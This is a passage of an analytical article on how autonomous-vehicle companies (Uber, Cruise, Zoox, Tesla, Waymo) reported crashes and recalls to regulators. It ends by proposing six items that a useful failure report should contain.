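Three days after the crash, the Tempe police released video from the car. In it, Herzberg appears out of near darkness about a second before the impact. The police chief had already told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a human or the automated system was driving. People then drove along the same road at night with their own cameras, and it looked far better lit in their recordings.

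The NTSB's investigators had access to the car's data, and their final report of November 2019 gives a very different account:

1. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.
2. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path correctly. Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.
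3. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back from braking for one second at this point, because of concerns about false alarms.
4. It sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel almost as the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and blamed both on an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's limited oversight as contributing factors. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

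The video didn't show what a person could see or what the software had detected. If NTSB investigators hadn't obtained the data, the dark street might have remained the accepted explanation.

#### Uber's re-run of the crash

Uber changed its software after the crash and ran the new version on the sensor data recorded that night. According to the company's results in the NTSB report, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact.

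At about 44 mph, the car travels 78 metres in those 4 seconds. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, less than a third of the deceleration in hard braking. If the detection result is right, the new software would have easily avoided the crash.

The re-run is good evidence that Uber corrected the failures that killed Herzberg, but much weaker evidence that the software would avoid other pedestrians, because the engineers designed the changes with this case in mind. It also doesn't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily. Uber had introduced the one-second delay to limit false alarms, and software that brakes for every uncertain object would pass the same test. A complete report would have included results for other pedestrians at night and the number of unnecessary stops per thousand miles.

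The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate each one. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in December 2018 and agreed two years later to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora.

### Cruise and the crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, which added to her serious injuries.

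Cruise's first public statement described how a human driver had hit a pedestrian and launched her in front of Cruise's car, and how hard the car had braked, but it omitted that the car had then dragged her.

The next day, Cruise employees met officials from the city, NHTSA and the California DMV. The DMV later said the video it saw had ended with the first stop, and it learned about the second movement from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole recording. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

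#### What the commissioned reviews found

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the crash. Cruise published both reports in January 2024.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings of 3 October. Cruise staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing it properly. Nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that employees had set out to deceive the regulators, and instead blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude and a preoccupation with correcting press reports that Cruise's car had caused the crash.

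Exponent found that the car moved because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to respond to side impacts by pulling out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. That maneuver was dangerous here because the software had not kept track of the woman, even though a side camera had captured her legs.

These reports are far more informative than a typical recall filing, and they include much that embarrassed Cruise. The finding about intent calls for the most caution, because it helped the client and rests partly on interviews with people who had reason to defend themselves. The technical findings are easier to trust because other investigators could check them against the car's data.

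#### An estimate of how often it could happen again

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that the vehicles would stay still after a crash of this kind. The company estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise deserves credit for publishing a rate, which Waymo didn't do in its recall filings on gates and school buses, but the range of one crash in 10 million to 100 million miles is harder to accept. Cruise's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance was 39% if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, and 5% if it was one in 100 million. The crash is therefore evidence for the higher rate, but weak evidence, because companies tend to make such estimates only after something has gone wrong. Cruise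 didn't publish its calculation, so readers can't judge it.

#### The penalties

| Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of crash reports under the Standing General Order |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

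The fines total about $2.1 million, very little for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash alone doesn't explain the decision.

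Cruise could have told regulators in one sentence that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The car hadn't caused the first collision, and engineers could correct the software fault. By leaving the dragging out, the company gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else it had told them.

### A similar failure at Zoox

On 8 May 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was turning in San Francisco when it braked to give way, and a person on an electric scooter ran into it. The rider fell beside the vehicle. The robotaxi then started moving again and completed its turn before stopping. It didn't touch the rider again, and the rider had minor injuries.

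Zoox recalled the software of 270 vehicles that month to keep them from moving after a collision when a person might be close by. The company publicly described how its vehicle had moved again after the collision, the kind of detail Cruise had omitted.

The resemblance to the Cruise crash also shows why publishing causes is useful. More than a year earlier, Exponent's report had explained how a car could endanger someone by moving after a collision. Any developer could have used the report to build a test with a person lying beside or under the car, and checked that the car stayed still. Zoox may well have had such a test, but if it did, the test didn't include the conditions that arose on 8 May. Knowing which conditions were missing would help other companies.

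### Tesla's withheld crash narratives

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA by February 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to mark every crash narrative as entirely confidential, so the public could see that a car had hit a fixed object but not how it happened.

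It also changed the severity of one earlier crash to include a hospital stay or visit, without announcing the change, according to the news site Electrek, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026). The order requires companies to correct severity, so the system worked as intended. But only someone who compared successive versions of the data would have noticed the change.

In May 2026, Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 crash narratives it had filed by then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concludes from them that Tesla's software wasn't at fault in most of the crashes, so the evidence Tesla had withheld for most of a year was largely in its favour.

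The narratives also showed that a person was driving the car remotely in two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The coded fields did not show this problem. In July 2025, a remote operator took over a car that wouldn't move forward, drove it over a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

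A third such crash followed in Houston. This time Tesla reported in a coded field that someone outside the car was driving, according to Electrek (2026). That makes remote driving much easier to find in the data, but three crashes aren't enough to judge its safety because Tesla doesn't publish how many times its operators have taken over. Three crashes would mean a rate of one in 100 if they had taken over 300 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 30,000 times.

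A September 2026 report from Dallas shows why the narrative matters even for a minor event. The coded data describe a collision with a fixed object and an injury that involved a hospital. In the narrative, which The Machine Record reproduces in *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later claimed to have sought medical care.

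#### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which covers about 1,000 vehicles. No crash prompted the inquiry, which concerns Tesla's certification of the vehicle under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS).

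Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, as American manufacturers do, and told NHTSA that the car meets every applicable federal safety standard. The agency wants to see the technical data behind that judgement, and is examining in particular how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. If Tesla is wrong, it may need an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 such vehicles a year.

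*No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, published by Outlook Business, reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the standards under which the Cybercab would comply. Tesla's head of engineering has said that the limit won't apply to the car. The outcome will depend on legal interpretation as well as tests, and even a valid certificate would be little evidence of how well the software drives.

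Members of the public can also start an inquiry, including into speeding that causes no crash and so would never appear in a crash report. In September, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones, and supplied links to three videos. On 9 October, the agency opened an inquiry, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether to grant the petition.

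### What common phrases establish

#### "Voluntary recall"

Waymo used this phrase for its school-bus recall, in a statement that Axios quoted. It means that NHTSA hadn't ordered the recall, but a company that finds a safety defect still has to report it. In the gate-and-chain filing, Waymo gave "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations" as its reason for the recall.

NHTSA opened an investigation before each of these two recalls. To judge how much initiative the company showed, a reader needs to know when the company first identified the fault, when it began to consider the fault a safety defect, and what NHTSA asked for between those two dates.

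#### "An area for improvement"

In the same filing, Waymo wrote that it had identified collisions with chains and gates as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA began its inquiry. This suggests the company's monitoring worked. It also means Waymo knew its cars were hitting barriers and kept them on the road while it developed a fix.

That may have been the right decision for low-speed collisions that injured nobody, but the filing omits the information needed to judge it: the date on which Waymo identified the problem, the number of collisions it knew of by then, and its reasons for continuing to drive near gates. The first listed collision happened 17 months before NHTSA opened its investigation and 23 months before the corrected release.

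#### "No collisions"

When California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, the company said that their encounters with construction zones "did not involve any injuries or collisions" (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). This doesn't contradict the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard, which was a judgment about what could happen next.

Waymo has reported 24 cars that entered closed lanes in 2026, too few for the absence of collisions to be reassuring. If the cars' outcomes were independent, no collisions in 24 entries would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 12% per entry. The evidence is weaker than that because several cars entered the same closures. Waymo could give a fuller account by publishing each car's speed, its closest distance to a worker and whether anyone had to move out of the way.

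In the school-bus filing, which NHTSA published, Waymo added that its sensors for detecting and avoiding people stayed "fully functional" while the cars passed the buses. That matters because a car that illegally passes a bus may still brake for a child. But a child can step out from in front of a bus too late for any car to stop, and Waymo would need to show how its cars perform in that situation at the speeds they were driving.

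#### "Better than human drivers"

This claim is meaningful only if it specifies the outcome being compared. When announcing the school-bus recall, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars had "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", or about 92% fewer. Even if that figure is right, it measures crashes, and the recall was for a traffic violation that had not caused any.

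Waymo claimed to be better than people at stopping for school buses, but its filing gives neither the human violation rate nor its own. The company's comparison after the Santa Monica collision also lacked the figures needed to check it.

### Why companies write so little

Lawyers have good reason to keep a filing short. An injured person can use a company's description of a fault in court, and the first description may be wrong. The stakes are higher in a criminal case, such as the one Arizona prosecutors brought against Uber's operator over Herzberg's death, which lasted until she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

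Secrecy can also protect a company's competitive position. A detailed account of a failure may reveal how the software interprets a scene, and a list of software versions shows how fast the company releases updates. NHTSA accepts that some of this information can be confidential, so the order lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields.

A company may also have a legitimate reason to withhold information while an investigation is unfinished. Companies that take part in an NTSB inquiry agree not to publish investigative information without permission. In April 2018, the board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California because Tesla had broken this agreement.

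Consumer advocates say the order lets companies hide too much. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that narratives can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened, and it objected to all three confidential fields. NHTSA answered that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

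The critics are right to object to blanket redaction. Tesla's competitors did not withhold their crash narratives, and Tesla released 17 of its own, which suggests that whole narratives are not trade secrets. NHTSA's instructions already require companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, so the agency could have enforced those instructions without changing the order.

Litigation and open inquiries justify leaving a cause unstated for a time, but not omitting an event the company knows happened, as Cruise did. A company that is still investigating can write that it doesn't yet know the cause, name the possibilities it is considering and give a date for its next update. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the number of encounters, the dates of a software release or the count of later failures, because they reveal almost nothing about how the software works.

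### What a useful report contains

A reader who wants to know whether a company has dealt with a failure needs six items:

- **Cause:** what the software detected, what it decided and why, in enough detail for another company to build a test.
- **Exposure:** how many times the fleet met the situation, as well as how many times it failed.
- **Test evidence:** the tests that the corrected software passed, the number of runs and the failures that remained.
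- **Date deployed:** when the first and last cars received the correction.
- **Later failures:** every similar event since then, with the software version and whether the company considers it related.
- **Outside verification:** who else examined the data, what access they had and who paid them.

The table shows scores for two of Waymo's recall filings. Each item gets one point if it is present and half a point if it is partly present.

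| Item | Gates and chains, May 2025 | School buses, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0: detection or response, without saying which | 1: names the release and explains how the change made cars drive on |
| Exposure | 0 | 0 |
| Test evidence | 0: "significantly reduced the likelihood" | 0: "successful validation" |
| Date deployed | 1: 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 1: 5 to 17 November 2025 |
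| Later failures | ½: lists a collision during installation, without the car's version | ½: dates the last related citation, but omits events without one |
| Outside verification | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1½ out of 6 | 2½ out of 6 |

The school-bus filing is clearly the better of the two. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in both, but in this one it explained the cause in the description of the defect. Other developers can learn from it that a feature for clearing the way can override a duty to stop. According to NHTSA's copy, the release with the fix also contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so even a fall in violations wouldn't show which change had worked.

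Both filings score zero on exposure, test evidence and outside verification, and the regulation doesn't clearly require any of the three. Waymo could supply the first two from its own records. For outside verification, it could give an independent laboratory a random sample of school-bus encounters, with the video and decision logs, and have it count the violations and publish the result.
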